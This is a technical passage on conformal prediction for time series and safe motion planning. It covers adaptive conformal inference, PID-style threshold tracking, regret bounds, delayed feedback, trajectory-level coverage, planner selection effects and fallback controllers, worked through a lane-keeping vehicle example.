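Suppose ACI runs on the vehicle under the gentler policy, k = 0.1. The radius settles near 2.50 and coverage near 90%, but at x = 4 that radius covers only 69% of outcomes. An excursion from the centre typically lasts around ten steps, and with γ = 0.005 the level hardly changes in that time. ACI corrects average coverage over all states but leaves the sets too small in the same dangerous states.

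The guarantee also allows past hits to offset later misses. After 200 hits in a row, the level has risen from 0.1 to 0.2, so the next set has a target coverage of only 80%. If the weather then worsens, ACI can miss 45 times in a row before its sets become infinite, and the overall miss rate will still be within the guaranteed limits. Long calm periods therefore make the sets small just when a change would do the most damage. A miss that leads to a crash can't be offset at all, because there are no later steps.

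Gibbs and Candès credit Bastani and colleagues with a related criticism, that ACI may achieve good coverage only by correcting past mistakes, without learning the right level. The level could swing between far too high and far too low, with the errors cancelling out.

One reply is to add assumptions about the data. Gibbs and Candès prove that, in their hidden Markov model, the fraction of misses is close to α with high probability. At the step size they use, however, this adds little to the bound that always holds. After 1,000 steps, the theorem allows a deviation of at least 17 percentage points at 95% confidence, compared with 18 for the bound, and beyond about 1,100 steps the bound is tighter. The theorem about single steps does more to address the criticism, as do methods that control a loss as well as the average.

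### Tracking the threshold directly

The infinite sets arise because ACI adjusts a quantile level. Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023), in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*, adjust the threshold itself:

q_{t+1} = q_t + η(err_t − α).

With η = 0.05, a miss widens the vehicle's radius by 0.045 and a hit narrows it by 0.005. If scores are at most B in absolute value, the fraction of misses differs from α by at most (B + η)/(ηT). The proof is the same as before, except that a threshold above B, rather than an infinite set, guarantees a hit.

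The engineer can run the method without knowing B. Normal errors have no upper limit, but the largest of 20,000 errors under the logging policy is typically about 4.8, which gives a bound of about 0.005. However, a sudden very large error widens the set by only 0.045, so a long run of misses can follow.

The researchers compared this tracker with a version of ACI that caps its sets at the largest score so far and therefore has no guarantee. They tested both on Amazon's share price, with four forecasters and two step-size settings. In every case, coverage was between 88% and 90% and the tracker's sets were smaller on average. The longest run of misses was 21 for capped ACI and 9 for the tracker.

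Their full method borrows from PID control, a standard way to steer a machine towards a set point, and adds an integrator and a scorecaster to the tracker. The integrator adds a correction based on the total number of extra misses so far. This correction can become infinite once that total reaches a slowly growing limit, which extends the guarantee to unbounded scores but means the sets can again be infinite. The scorecaster, a second model, predicts the next threshold from past data. For the vehicle, it could learn that errors grow with distance from the centre.

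The table compares ACI with the full method on half-hourly electricity demand in New South Wales, scaled between 0 and 1. Both use an autoregressive forecaster and target 90% coverage.

| | ACI | PID control |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 89.9% | 90.0% |
| Longest run of misses | 3 | 2 |
| Median set size | 0.406 | 0.178 |
| 95th percentile of set size | infinite | 0.252 |
| Average set size | infinite | 0.177 |

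The two methods would look equally good on coverage alone. Angelopoulos and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to the scorecaster, which captured daily cycles that the forecaster had missed. They warn that a scorecaster adds noise when the errors contain no pattern to learn.

In another experiment, the official ensemble forecasts of weekly COVID-19 deaths in California had 82% coverage at an 80% target, but missed in 8 of 10 weeks during the winter wave of 2020–21. PID control missed in 3 of those weeks, because its scorecaster could use errors from other states. The PID control sets were 37% larger on average over the whole period.

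### Regret and coverage in every window

The pinball loss penalises sets that are too large as well as misses. If the threshold is q and the score turns out to be s, the loss is

(1 − α)(s − q) for a miss and α(q − s) for a hit.

At a 90% target, the loss is 0.9 when the threshold is too low by 1 and 0.1 when it is too high by 1. The 90% quantile of the scores is the fixed threshold that minimizes the total loss, and the tracker's update is a gradient step on the loss. Regret is a method's total loss minus that of the best fixed threshold in hindsight. The everything-or-nothing predictor has high regret, so a regret bound rules it out.

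However, low regret does not guarantee coverage. *AdaptiveConformal* (Susmann, Chambaz and Josse, 2023) gives an example in which every score equals 1. A threshold of 0.999 never covers the outcome, but its regret at a 90% target is 0.9 after 1,000 steps.

Liu, Dobriban and Orabona (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms*, close this gap with linearised regret, which replaces each loss with a straight line that has the loss's slope at the chosen threshold. After a miss, the linearised loss keeps falling without limit as the threshold rises. In the example, the linearised regret against a threshold of 2 is about 901. They prove that, for any method, a suitable bound on linearised regret implies a bound on coverage error. Their own method, which they derive from algorithms for investing in two assets, needs no step size.

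A method with low regret over a whole run can still perform badly for part of it. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (Gibbs and Candès, 2023) introduces DtACI, which runs several copies of ACI in parallel, each with its own step size. DtACI gives more weight to copies with low recent pinball loss and picks a level at random according to the weights. At every step it redistributes a small share of the total weight equally among the copies, so a copy with a large step size that performs poorly while the data are stable can still gain most of the weight after a shift. DtACI bounds regret on every window of a chosen length. An earlier method, AgACI, sums losses over the whole past and can therefore react slowly to an abrupt change.

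*Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (Bhatnagar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) bounds the regret on windows of every length at once. Its method starts a new threshold tracker at each step and runs it for a limited time. In the simplest version, the number of steps is the largest power of two that divides the starting step number, so the tracker from step 96 runs for 32 steps and the one from step 97 for a single step. The method averages the active trackers, giving more weight to those that have performed better. After a shift, some of the active trackers have been updated only on new data.

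If all scores lie between 0 and D, the regret on any window of k steps in a run of length T is at most 15D√(k(log T + 1)). This rate is nearly the best possible, but the constant is large. With a 90% target and T = 10,000, the bound is informative only for windows longer than about 2,800 steps, because the loss of any threshold between 0 and D is already at most 0.9D per step. The paper also proves approximate coverage on every window, but only under regularity assumptions and when the true quantile changes slowly enough.

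The experimental results are better than the constant suggests. The table shows averages over 4,227 daily series from a forecasting competition. The forecaster is based on boosted trees, the coverage target is 90%, and each series has 120 test steps. The last column is the largest difference between actual and target coverage over any 20 consecutive steps.

| Method | Coverage | Width | Worst local error |
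|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal on all past scores | 76.9% | 0.184 | 46.6 points |
| Weights that favour recent scores | 81.8% | 0.183 | 42.0 points |
| Earlier version of DtACI, adjusting the level | 84.6% | 0.169 | 30.8 points |
| The same, adjusting the threshold | 87.5% | 0.169 | 24.0 points |
| Strongly adaptive method | 86.9% | 0.162 | 21.3 points |

Even a predictor with exactly 90% coverage at every step would have a worst local error of about 13 points by chance. The strongly adaptive method removes most of the avoidable error and has the narrowest sets, but its overall coverage is 3 points below target.

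All these methods adapt the level or threshold but leave old scores unchanged. Jun and Ohn (2026), in *Online Conformal Inference with Retrospective Adjustment for Faster Adaptation to Distribution Shift*, recompute all the errors in a recent window each time the model learns from a new point. They report coverage near the target with sets up to about 30% narrower than existing online methods produce. Their shortcut for recomputing errors works for kernel ridge regression and similar models, but an engineer using a general neural network would have to retrain it many times.

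### Letting the steps shrink

With a constant step size, the sets never settle, even when nothing is changing. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes*, prove that on independent data with a fixed score, the coverage of a threshold tracker's next set reaches both 0% and 100% infinitely often. Any finite run of hits or misses eventually happens by chance, and a long enough run drives the threshold to an extreme. For small steps this is mostly a theoretical concern. ACI's level would have to drift almost seven standard deviations to reach 0 with γ = 0.005, but only about two with γ = 0.05.

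If the step size η_t shrinks over time, the fraction of misses after T steps still differs from α by at most (B + η₁)/(η_T T) on every sequence with scores between 0 and B. With steps proportional to t^(−0.6), for example, the threshold also converges to the correct quantile on independent data if that quantile is unique.

The drawback is that the radius adapts slowly to a late shift. With η_t = t^(−0.6), the step size at t = 10,000 is 0.004. If the motor wears out then, the radius has to rise by 0.59, which takes about 150 extra misses. The engineer can reset the step size after detecting a shift. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the long-run guarantee still holds if resets are rare enough and the steps do not shrink too fast.

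### The price of a tight average

Smaller steps weaken the long-run guarantee in exchange for steadier coverage. Gui and colleagues determine how much of this exchange is unavoidable. Call the number of steps on which a method disagrees with their ideal predictor its cumulative error. If the covered fraction must stay within κT^(−b) of its target on every sequence, the smallest cumulative error that any method can guarantee on independent data is of order

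√T for b ≤ 1/2, and T^b for b > 1/2.

The √T arises because the threshold has to be learned. After t steps, the best available threshold still has a coverage error of order 1/√t, and these errors add up to order √T with or without a constraint.

The T^b comes from the constraint. If the run is divided into blocks of about T^(2−2b) steps, the ideal predictor's number of misses in each block varies by about T^(1−b), which is as much as the constraint allows. A constrained method must therefore depart from the ideal predictor about T^(1−b) times per block. There are T^(2b−1) blocks, so the departures add up to T^b.

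A simple truncation rule attains the best rate. It runs split conformal prediction on all past scores and keeps count of E, the number of misses so far minus its target. Before each step t it checks what could happen next:

- If a miss would raise E above κt^(1−b), it returns the set of all outcomes.
- If a hit would lower E below −κt^(1−b), it returns the empty set.
- Otherwise it returns the ordinary split conformal set.

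The table shows what this means after 10,000 steps with κ = 2. For comparison, the ideal predictor's number of misses has a standard deviation of 30. The last two columns give orders of magnitude and omit constant factors.

| b | Most extra misses allowed | Cumulative error, truncation | Cumulative error, threshold tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1,262 | 100 | 400 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 100 | 1,000 |
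| 0.7 | 32 | 630 | 2,500 |

The threshold tracker, which Gui and colleagues treat as a form of ACI, needs step sizes proportional to t^(−(1−b)) to meet the same constraint. Its threshold keeps fluctuating by about the square root of the step size, and its cumulative error grows like T^((1+b)/2), which is faster than the best rate for every b between 0 and 1. In 500 simulated runs of 250,000 steps, the tracker accumulated error faster than truncation at all three values of b.

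Truncation handles a real shift poorly, though. Suppose the motor wears out after 10,000 healthy steps and b = 0.5. The old scores keep the ordinary threshold too low, and truncation does not start until about 200 extra misses have accumulated, which takes more than 2,000 steps. ACI with γ = 0.005 recovers most of its coverage in about 220 steps. When truncation does start, it makes the set infinite rather than slightly larger. Gui and colleagues leave open how to combine their constraint with informative sets under drift.

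No online method can guarantee both short intervals and correct long-run coverage on every sequence, according to Srinivas (2025) in *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees*. On exchangeable sequences, an online method can come close to the target coverage with intervals no longer than the best fixed interval in hindsight. On arbitrary sequences, any method that keeps its average length within a given factor of that interval's length must sometimes miss several times more often than the target allows.

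### When outcomes arrive late

Feedback on a prediction ten steps ahead arrives ten steps later, so the natural solution is to update the current level or threshold with whichever result has just arrived. *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (2026) proves that with a delay of τ steps, the coverage error of such a threshold rule is at most (B + τη)/(ηT), where B is the width of the range of possible outcomes. The same argument works for ACI's level. With γ = 0.005, a ten-step delay raises the maximum number of extra misses on any sequence from 21 to 30.

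Another option is to run ten copies of ACI, each handling every tenth step. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) suggests this approach for its own algorithm. Each copy receives its feedback before it has to predict again, so the original proof applies to it directly. But each copy could have 21 extra misses, or 210 in total, and would learn from only a tenth of the data.

The long-run bound understates the practical effect of a delay. With γ = 0.05, recovery from the worn motor takes about 22 steps without a delay, and a ten-step delay is nearly half that. The sets also grow too wide, because misses from earlier, narrower sets keep arriving after the sets are wide enough. A smaller γ reduces this overshoot but slows the recovery. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) notes that earlier experiments with multi-step forecasts had not systematically studied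 how delay affects adaptation, or how the effect depends on the persistence of the process.

A planner usually needs sets for several horizons at once. *Online conformal inference for multi-step time series forecasting* (2024) runs a separate PID-style update for each horizon, and its main method also uses the correlation between successive multi-step errors. This controls the long-run average coverage at each horizon separately, but not how often at least one set along a ten-step path misses.

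Some outcomes never arrive. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) handles this by discarding any response that is more than D rounds late, and the constants in its guarantees grow by a factor of D. If ACI skips the update when an outcome is missing, its guarantee holds only for the steps whose outcomes arrive. For example, if the vehicle's position sensor tends to fail in strong gusts, the level adjusts to calm weather, and coverage can be exactly 90% on the recorded outcomes while most of the unrecorded ones fall outside their prediction sets.

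## From prediction sets to a safety claim about a whole trajectory

Suppose an engineer wants to show that a vehicle will complete a run of 100 steps without an accident, except with probability 0.001. Prediction sets can support this claim through an argument with five premises:

1. Each prediction set contains the next state with a known probability.
2. The sets contain every state of a run at once, except with probability α.
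3. This holds under the policy that will actually run, even if a planner chose that policy by using the sets.
4. It also holds in the states where failure is possible.
5. Every trajectory that stays inside the sets is safe.

If all five hold, a run fails with probability at most α.

If the sets cover whole runs with probability 1 − α under the deployed policy, and every covered run is safe, then the average failure probability is at most α, even if the misses are concentrated in dangerous states. To make the same claim for a particular kind of run, such as one on an icy road, the engineer also needs coverage in dangerous states.

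Coverage in every state would also make most of the argument easy. If, with the engineer's actual calibration set, the sets miss with probability at most 0.00001 for every state and action, then the chance of a miss in 100 steps is at most 0.001 under any policy, including one that a planner found by searching through the sets. But no method can guarantee such coverage without assumptions about the dynamics, so the engineer has to establish the premises separately.

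### Covering every step of a run

Over 100 steps, 90% prediction sets miss ten times on average. To cover all the steps together, the engineer can use a union bound, which limits the probability of at least one miss to the sum of the miss probabilities at each step. If that sum must be at most 0.001 and is divided equally, each step is allowed a miss probability of 0.00001. Alternatively, the engineer can treat each complete run as a single data point and use its largest error as the score. A threshold calibrated on these scores covers all the steps at once.

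| Total failure probability 0.001 over 100 steps | Union bound | Largest score in each run |
|---|---|---|
| Miscoverage level for calibration | 0.00001 | 0.001 |
| Fewest calibration points for a finite set | 99,999 | 999 complete runs |
| Failure bound if coverage falls short by 0.01 | over 1, so no guarantee | 0.011 |

The difference in data is small if the vehicle has settled, because all steps can then share one threshold. The union bound needs 99,999 independent transitions in that case, about as many as 999 runs contain. But errors often vary over a run. For example, a forecast made at the start is less accurate for later steps. The union bound then needs a separate threshold for each step, which takes 99,999 complete runs, or about 10 million transitions.

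The union bound also makes the sets too large when misses cluster in the same runs. In their survey, Lindemann and colleagues compared the union bound with the largest-score method on simulated pedestrians, using 20 steps, 596 calibration runs and a 95% target. The union bound covered 99.4% of paths, and the largest-score method covered 94.6%. For the vehicle under the logging policy, both methods give a radius of about 5.1 at a failure probability of 0.001, because errors that large are so rare that two seldom occur in the same run.

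The errors need to be scaled before taking their maximum, because otherwise the steps with the worst forecasts determine the radius for all the others. The survey's simplest remedy is to divide each step's error by the largest error at that step in a separate set of runs. Rahaman and colleagues also scale the errors and take a single maximum over planning times, forecast horizons and surrounding agents.

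A coverage gap of 0.01 matters little at a 90% target but is too large for this safety argument. Under the union bound, the gaps add up to 1 over 100 steps, so the bound guarantees nothing. Even when calibration uses whole runs, the gap raises the failure bound from the target of 0.001 to 0.011. The best mixing bound for 1,000 of the vehicle's transitions leaves a gap of about this size, as does the learned density ratio in Mittal and Gupta's robot-arm experiment.

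Independent runs avoid the mixing gap because correlation within a run does not affect the exchangeability of complete runs. But they must still resemble the runs that follow. Lee and Matni point out that runs that vary in length, or whose starting states are not drawn independently from one distribution, do not easily reduce to the independent case.

The minimum of 999 runs gives only a marginal guarantee. The threshold is then the largest calibration score, and the true miss probability is above 0.001 for about 37% of calibration sets and above 0.003 for 5%. To have 95% confidence that the miss probability is at most 0.001, the engineer needs 2,995 runs, calculated from the exact Beta distribution.

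Simpler formulas can require far more runs. One in the survey raises the quantile level by √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), where n is the number of runs and 1 − δ is the confidence. It would need about 1.5 million runs. Another, designed for small failure rates, would need about 17,000. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues use the first formula when they update a car's policy. With 1,000 runs per update and 95% confidence, they cannot certify a failure probability below about 3.9%.

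### How a planner selects the model's errors

Let the lane extend 4 units to each side of its centre. A planner uses the learned model, which predicts 0.5x + u, and the logged 90% radius of 1.90. At each step it applies the smallest steering correction that keeps the whole prediction set inside the lane:

|0.5x + u| + 1.90 ≤ 4.

Without steering, this condition holds whenever |x| is at most 4.2, which includes the entire lane, so the planner never steers. The real vehicle then follows the random walk x′ = x + w and leaves the lane after about 21 steps on average. Under the logging policy, it is outside the lane at only about one step in 1,900.

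The average coverage of the one-step sets falls only from 90% to about 84% during these runs. But at x = 4, coverage is 46%, because the prediction set extends from 0.1 to 3.9 while the next state centres on 4. The model wrongly predicts that the vehicle will drift halfway back to the centre by itself. A planner that searches for low-effort actions relies on this error, so the misses occur at the edge of the lane.

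A planner can also favor actions with overly optimistic predictions when it chooses within a single state. Suppose 20 actions are equally safe, and the model's errors for them are independent and normal with standard deviation 1. A prediction set with radius 1.645 contains the outcome of any fixed action 90% of the time. But if the planner picks the action that looks safest, the set contains its outcome only when none of the 20 predictions is too optimistic by more than 1.645, which has probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Calibrating each set at 99.5% would cover all 20 outcomes at once with probability at least 90%, but this correction doesn't work for a planner that searches a continuous range of actions, because it requires a finite number of them.

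The engineer can freeze the planner and calibrate on its runs, but if the planner then adopts the new radius, its policy changes again. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues address this loop by adding margins before each update. Density ratios and *Conformal Policy Control* also allow the policy to change, but not between deterministic policies like the vehicle's.

Much of the control literature avoids the problem by predicting something the planner does not influence. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) uses a neural network to forecast how pedestrians will move. It assumes that the robot's own dynamics are known and that the robot's actions do not change how the pedestrians walk. Whether a pedestrian stays inside the predicted region then does not depend on the robot's plan, so the planner can search over any number of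 plans without affecting coverage.

They argue that this assumption holds approximately when a car drives conservatively. It is much less plausible when the car and a pedestrian have to negotiate who goes first. The assumption fails for a learned model of the vehicle's own dynamics, because the planner chooses the model's inputs.

### Misses in rare conditions

Scoring a whole run by its largest error keeps misses in dangerous states from being averaged out over thousands of uneventful steps. If the sets fail whenever the vehicle nears the edge of its lane, every run that gets near the edge counts as a miss.

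Misses can still cluster in a few kinds of runs. Suppose one run in 1,000 takes place on ice, and all of those runs and only those runs end in a crash. The average failure probability is 0.001, so the guarantee holds. To certify the same failure probability on ice, the engineer needs at least 999 icy runs, which would take about a million ordinary runs to collect. Testing deliberately on ice takes far fewer runs, but the engineer first has to realise that ice matters.

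Reweighting and shift budgets can account for a population with more ice, but their guarantees are still averages over that population. Like them, mixing bounds and adaptive conformal inference do not control which runs the misses occur in.

### From sets to safe trajectories

For collision avoidance, geometry justifies the last premise. Suppose the robot must stay 1 metre away from a pedestrian, and the prediction set is a circle of radius 2 metres around the predicted position. If the robot plans to be at least 3 metres from the predicted position, it will be at least 1 metre from the pedestrian wherever the pedestrian is in the circle. The same reasoning works for any safety measure that changes by at most a known amount per metre of prediction error.

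For the vehicle's own motion, the engineer can compute a reachable set, which contains every state the vehicle could get to if each next state lay in its prediction set. Under u = −kx, a vehicle within r of the centre has a next state within

|0.5 − k| · r + q,

where q is the radius of the prediction set. For the gentler policy, k = 0.1, this settles at r = q/0.6. A miss rate of 0.00001 on the logged data requires q = 5.1, so the vehicle should stay within 8.5 units.

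The geometry is correct, but q came from the old policy. Under the new policy, the sets miss with probability 0.0008 per step, which is 80 times the permitted rate. The vehicle is more than 8.5 units out at about 20 times the permitted miss rate. At a 90% target, the same policy change only doubled the miss rate. When errors are normal, a moderate increase in spread multiplies the probability of rare events far more than that of common ones, so a shift that seems tolerable in tests at 90% can still invalidate a claim about rare failures.

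The prediction sets must also cover the quantity that matters for safety. In the survey's reachability example, a small network predicts a robot's position ten steps ahead, and the calibrated bound shows, at a 95% level, that the predicted position lies in a given circle of radius 3. The bound applies to the predicted position because the score uses the network's output. A claim about the robot's actual position would also need recorded positions.

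Finally, the planner has to find a safe plan at every step, as the safety theorem in the 2022 paper by Lindemann and colleagues assumes. They tested two controllers among three simulated pedestrians, with 2,000 calibration paths, 20 steps and a 95% target. The first fixed its whole plan at the start, using sets that grew with the forecast horizon. The second replanned at every step, and its proof requires only that the one-step sets hold jointly. Replanning reduced the average value of the objective function, which both controllers minimize, from 414 to 367. The sets for the initial forecasts, built with a union bound, covered 498 of 500 test paths.

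A harder test used the driving simulator CARLA, with four pedestrians at an intersection and 1,500 calibration runs. Each run had 60 planning steps, but the researchers computed the prediction sets for 30 to save calibration data. Over all 60 steps, a union bound on those sets gives 90% coverage rather than the intended 95%. The researchers also made two changes that the theorem does not cover. They used the smallest radius found across planning times for each forecast horizon, and they let the planner violate the enlarged safety distance when it could not otherwise find a plan.

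The car violated the safety constraint in 1 of 100 runs. This is a good result for a 95% target, but the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure probability is about 4.7%.

### When one collision ends the run

Adaptive conformal inference needs no assumption about the policy or about how other agents react, but it guarantees only an average over time. Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents*, set out to bound the probability of a safety violation at every step. Their theorem bounds its average instead. If a safe plan always exists, then over T steps

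average probability of being safe ≥ 1 − α − (α₁ + γ)/(γT),

where α is now the permitted miss rate per step, α₁ the starting level and γ the step size.

Multiplying by T bounds the expected number of violations in a run by αT + 1 + α₁/γ. This bound is greater than 1 for any target, step size or run length, so it cannot show that the probability of a collision is below 1.

Dixit and colleagues replace the infinite sets in the original proof with finite sets based on a physical limit. An obstacle can accelerate only so much in one step, so the one-step error has a maximum, and a set of that size always contains the outcome. This substitution is sound if the limit is correct. But they also stop the level from falling below zero, which their proof does not cover. As a result, the sets can shrink again after a miss before enough hits have offset it.

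They tested the planner in simulation on a drone avoiding a thrown frisbee, with 1,000 runs at each permitted failure rate. The planner updated 20 times a second and looked ten steps ahead, but the theorem covers only its one-step sets. They compared it with an earlier method that uses bootstrap estimates of the forecast's variance, and with an extended Kalman filter, a standard estimator that here assumes normally distributed errors. The table gives results for permitted failure rates of 2.5% and 5%, in that order.

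| Method | Runs in which planning stayed feasible | Success in those runs | Average closest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive conformal sets | 83.8%, 80.9% | 99.2%, 100% | 2.9, 2.7 |
| Bootstrap variance | 87.4%, 90.3% | 100%, 100% | 14.2, 5.0 |
| Extended Kalman filter | 97.1%, 97.6% | 100%, 100% | 5.3, 4.3 |

The adaptive sets let the drone fly closest to the frisbee, which Dixit and colleagues count as an advantage because it avoids needless detours. But the planner failed to find a plan in one-sixth to one-fifth of runs, and the theorem does not apply when that happens. They attribute these failures to sudden changes in set size when the step size is too large. The sets used the last 30 measurements of the frisbee, whereas ordinary calibration at a 97.5% target would need at least 39.

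One way to use adaptation without relying on its average coverage is to compute an adaptive set alongside a fixed set calibrated on complete runs, and plan with the larger of the two at each step. The combined set misses no more often than the fixed one, so any guarantee for the fixed set remains valid, and the adaptive set can still respond to a shift that the calibration runs did not contain. This gives up the narrow sets that adaptation produces in calm periods.

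### What a fallback controller restores

A fallback controller is a simple controller that takes over when the planner has no acceptable plan, for example by braking to a stop. Dixit and colleagues leave adding one to future work. To include it in a proof, the engineer must identify a region of states from which the fallback keeps the system safe, and the planner may choose only actions whose whole prediction set lies in that region. As long as the prediction sets contain the states that actually occur, a safe action always exists. An infinite prediction set becomes useful because it triggers the fallback.

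In the lane example, suppose the fallback steers all the way back to the centre whenever the vehicle is more than 1 unit from it. The planner is as wrong as before and never steers. Leaving the lane in one step now takes a gust of at least 3 units, which has a probability of about 0.14%. The probability of leaving the lane at some point in 100 steps is therefore at most 14%, compared with over 99% for the planner alone.

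This improvement comes from the true dynamics and the strength of the gusts, not from conformal prediction. The engineer has to know the dynamics and the gusts at least well enough to analyse the fallback. If the fallback relied on the same wrong model, it could fail in the same states as the planner. No fallback can meet a target of 0.001 in this lane, since even steering back to the centre at every step leaves a 0.6% chance of departure over 100 steps.

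A fallback also has to start in time. One approach uses a shield, a component that removes unsafe actions before the planner can choose them. For planners that observe the state only partially, *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024) builds shields during planning from adaptive prediction regions around other agents. The coverage of these regions holds only on average over time.

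Another approach is runtime verification, which monitors a run in progress and predicts whether it will meet its specification. If 1% of runs would end in failure, a monitor with 95% marginal coverage could be wrong about all of them and still meet its target. Methods that make such monitors robust to distribution shift account for a change in the population of runs, but their coverage is still an average over the new population. To justify a fallback, the engineer needs to know how often the monitor detects runs that are about to fail.

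### Is a probabilistic guarantee enough?

In their survey, Lindemann and colleagues make the best case for accepting a probabilistic guarantee. Traditional verification means proving that a property holds for every permitted input. For neural networks this problem is NP-hard, so exact methods do not scale to large networks. Faster methods use approximations and often fail to confirm properties that are true. Both usually depend on the type of network, and random noise makes them harder to apply. Conformal prediction avoids these problems, but a positive answer is correct only with a chosen probability.

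Absolute safety is impossible for many systems. The gusts acting on the vehicle have no upper limit, so the vehicle eventually leaves the lane under any controller. A verifier who assumes a limit on the gusts can prove a stronger safety claim, but then has to justify that limit, probably with data.

The first objection to such a safety claim is that its probability depends on the distribution of inputs. When a verification problem has no natural input distribution, the engineer can create one, for example by sampling uniformly from the permitted range. The survey warns users to check whether their distribution is natural or created in this way. A 99.9% guarantee under uniform sampling does not bound the failure rate on real roads, where dangerous inputs may be much more common.

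The statistical approach also needs many calibration runs when failures must be rare. A fleet that completes a million runs a year, each with a failure probability of 0.001, has 1,000 failures a year on average. Reducing the permitted probability to one in a million requires at least 999,999 calibration runs, and the distribution would have to stay the same throughout their collection. A proof from physical limits does not need more data as the permitted probability falls.

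An engineer with 999 runs of the finished controller could also test it directly, without a dynamics model or a geometric argument. In the survey's general method, the score measures how badly a run violates its specification, and the controller passes if all 999 calibration runs were safe. The probability that the controller passes and the next run then fails is at most 0.001. This guarantee is weaker than a bound on the failure rate of a controller that has passed. A controller that fails in 0.2% of runs would still pass about 14% of the time.

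Prediction sets offer more than this test when the same calibration data can serve many controllers. If pedestrians ignore the car, for example, the engineer can reuse old recordings of them for every new planner. But with a learned model of the vehicle's own dynamics, recalibrating the sets for each new planner may take about as many new runs as testing that planner directly.
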